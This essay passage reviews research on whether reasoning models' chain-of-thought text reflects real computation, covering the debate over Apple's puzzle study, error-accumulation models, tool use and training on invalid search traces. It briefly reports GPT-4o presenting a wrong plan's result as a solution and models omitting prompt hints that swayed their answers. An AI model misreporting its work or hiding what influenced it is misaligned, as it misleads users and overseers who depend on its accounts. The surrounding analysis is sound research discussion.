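Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. He objected that the models could have run out of tokens. But at about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, and an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,600. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. In an example from social media, a model described the pattern and wrote that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long.

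This explains some failures but not the main ones. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Shortening the answer would not by itself explain an illegal move.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and the study had marked models wrong for not finding one. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and adds that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

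He also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the procedure, a standard exercise for programming students, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves themselves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and gave it the resulting position before each new request. It still failed at around eight discs, so the length of a single answer was not the whole problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving discs back and forth without making progress. On River Crossing, the number of pairs had been a poor measure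 of difficulty. The same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to get everyone across.

### Why long procedures fail

The simplest explanation is that small risks of error add up, as they do in the five-cups puzzle. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) calculates that a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would finish the 8,191 moves for 13 discs only 44% of the time. But a constant risk doesn't fit Apple's results. If a constant risk put the first error at move 40 on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would finish the 31 moves for five discs less than half the time, but it almost always finished them.

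Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the risk grows with the length of the task. Whenever the network looks back over its text, attention gives a little weight to tokens that don't matter, and the resulting error grows as the text gets longer. While the error is small, the right token still wins, and writing it down wipes the error out. Past a certain threshold, a wrong token wins. From this they derive the accuracy for a task of length c:

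accuracy = γ( q/2, q/(2rc²) ) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise, q is the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. For q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), which gives the last column below when r = 0.0001, a value chosen for illustration. The middle column assumes a constant risk that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves.

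| Moves | Constant risk (%) | Growing error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 98 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 |
| 400 | 16 | 6 |

A growing error produces the pattern Apple saw, in which accuracy is nearly perfect at first and then falls steeply. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied a rule that determines every move and gave the discs random labels so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy still fell sharply with length, following the formula's curve. They conclude that small errors pile up and that reasoning does not collapse.

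Their formula has two adjustable numbers, and other causes could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro until they made the model follow one fixed method. They mostly agree on the facts, though, with Shojaee and colleagues, who had complained that the models could not execute steps reliably even when given the procedure. The two groups disagree mainly about whether unreliable execution counts as a failure of reasoning.

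Marcus, who welcomed Apple's paper, admits that many people also go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, and adds that this is why we invented computers. Khan and colleagues let the models run Python programs. Working only in text, OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run programs, it solved that puzzle and another with 20 pairs and a boat for four. The 20-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100 pairs with the same boat and no tools. It is more telling that o4-mini's first plan for the 20 pairs was wrong, and that it found the error by running a simulation and then changed its method. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a wrong plan and presented the result as a solution.

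Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would defeat the purpose of the test. A teacher who sets an exam on integration already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Their reply is fair if the question is what the written steps can do, but less so if the question is what a person can get from the system.

### Do newer models still fail?

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He did not describe the quirk, and he agreed that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Apple's four puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

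*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests from that spring on a wider range of puzzles. Models got further with the Tower of Hanoi than with most of the others, probably because its solution repeats one pattern at every size, but they eventually failed there too, losing track of the discs.

The closest test of newer models uses a different task. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, ask a model to discover a hidden rule piece by piece. It receives the pieces already found and 32 rows of ones and zeros. It has to cancel the effect of the known pieces in every row and then find which three of twelve variables form the next piece. A guess would be right once in 220 tries. With 127 known pieces, about half of which apply to any row, this takes roughly 2,000 small calculations. Correct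 answers out of all attempts were:

| Known pieces | GPT-5.6 Sol, text only | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, text only | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

An overloaded server caused four of Sol's six failures in the bottom row. Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller Qwen models solve one step with a program. They then left the program and its output in the text but stopped the models from running code. On the next step, both models scored under 1%. As with Apple's puzzles, having the written procedure did not help them carry it out.

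A model newer than GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, still failed at a long exact procedure when it had only its own text to work with, so the whole pattern is unlikely to have come from a quirk of 2025 models. This does not refute Bubeck, because the newer models might now handle the Tower of Hanoi, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

### Training on the wrong working

Kambhampati's group doubts that the meaning of the text matters much. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* summarises their experiments. In one, they trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example had a maze, a record of how the search program A* solved it, and the path. A* keeps lists of the squares it has explored and those it has yet to explore, so another program can check whether a record written by the model is valid.

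Models trained on correct records often wrote an invalid record and then a correct path, or a valid record and then a wrong path, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The group then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of another. These models did as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes better. Only models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped records did worse, which led the group to suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. Further training with GRPO raised the number of correct paths even in the models trained on swapped records, but their records stayed almost entirely invalid.

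They found something similar when they trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. Models trained on right answers with wrong intermediate steps outperformed models trained on right answers with right steps.

These experiments show that a model can benefit from intermediate text that makes no sense as an account of the problem, but not that the text of a model like R1 is of this kind. For a model trained on swapped records, the record contains nothing about its own maze, so training doesn't teach it to use the record as an account of that maze. Perhaps the records help as strings of dots do, by giving the network more positions to work in. A model trained on ordinary text, however, has learned that "44 + 58 =" usually comes before 102, and Lanham and colleagues' altered percentage shows one such model relying on a number it had just written. The training experiments with the game Countdown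 also suggest that the content of the reasoning matters, since examples of meaningless reasoning did little for Llama, while examples of real search with wrong answers helped a great deal.

The group's results on length are harder to explain away. When the group gave a model trained on complicated mazes trivial ones without walls, which A* would solve almost immediately, the model often wrote extremely long records, in many cases until it reached its length limit. A chain of thought's length is therefore an unreliable measure of how much work a problem needs, and longer chains in newer models do not by themselves show deeper thinking.

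### State without narration

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle view between reading the text as thoughts and dismissing it as noise. It suggests that the tokens store the state of a computation without describing how the computation was carried out. It compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They might write down intermediate results but leave out the mental arithmetic behind them, or use abbreviations that only they can decode. The model is in a similar position because each new token depends only on the text so far.

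Their example is a program for the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To find each new number, the program multiplies the first earlier number by the last, the second by the second-to-last, and so on, then adds the products: 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42. A program that adds one number at a time to its list needs every earlier entry to find 42. But the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how the program computed it, because the multiplications are missing. A variant could work out two numbers at a time and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Another could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when reading it back, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead a reader but not affect how well the program works.

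The whiteboard comparison is misleading in one respect. The person forgets everything that isn't on the board, whereas a transformer can use the vectors it computed at every earlier position, or recompute them from the same text. Later steps can therefore use results that never appeared in the text, although only the tokens can lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

This view accounts for the evidence better than either extreme. It allows the text to be essential on hard problems, as in AQuA, and to contain many steps the answer doesn't depend on. It also allows a model to use a private code, but gives no reason to think models usually do. The rewording test suggests the 2023 model did not, since a paraphrase would break a code that depends on exact wording.

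Researchers often test whether the text reports the true causes of an answer by slipping a hint into the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Models often don't. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this test of faithfulness is too strict. One of its experiments replaces each chain that failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain affected it, even though the chain never mentioned the hint. Such a chain is part of the computation but an incomplete report of it, so readers have reason to distrust it when they want to know whether the hint influenced the answer.

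### The quarrel over words

Kambhampati calls the intermediate text "mumblings". In his interview with Quanta Magazine, he compares it to muttering words to jog one's memory, where it hardly matters which words one uses as long as they bring back something useful. His working hypothesis is that the text makes it likelier that the model will retrieve a suitable answer from patterns in its training data. He and his colleagues describe the text as an addition to the prompt, which the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, it only has to satisfy

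P(solved | T + addition) > P(solved | T)

and nothing in that condition requires the addition to make sense to a person. He agrees that the models achieve remarkable things. His complaint is about calling the text "thoughts", which he thinks gives people false confidence and researchers false explanations. In one of his group's studies, people who could not check an answer themselves trusted it more when they saw the model's working, whether the answer was right or wrong.

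Bubeck takes the opposite view. When the magazine asked whether a proof checker had helped OpenAI's model disprove Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, he replied that the model "is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use proof checkers when they reason. He added that anyone could read the chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The large American companies do not publish their models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders cannot judge how human the original reads.

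Even if the text reads like human reasoning, it may not report what caused the answer. Kambhampati's group cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people's explanations of their own behaviour also often miss its real causes. So Bubeck could be right that the models reason somewhat as we do, and Kambhampati could also be right that nobody should take the text as a reliable record.

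Melanie Mitchell is closer to Kambhampati, but in her summary for the magazine she concedes the other side's main point, that training models to write such text works. She adds that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that one can often remove much of it. To explain why people overlook this, she cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

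Researchers have since come close to doing this with a language model. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in Olmo's training text, "chicken" triggered written solutions just as well, so the effect did not depend on the ordinary meaning of "okay". Under McDermott's rule, the case for treating the numbers in a calculation as reasoning is stronger. Someone who had never heard the phrase "chain of thought" could change a percentage in the middle of the text, see the model carry the wrong figure through to its answer, and conclude that this part of the text was a step in the calculation.
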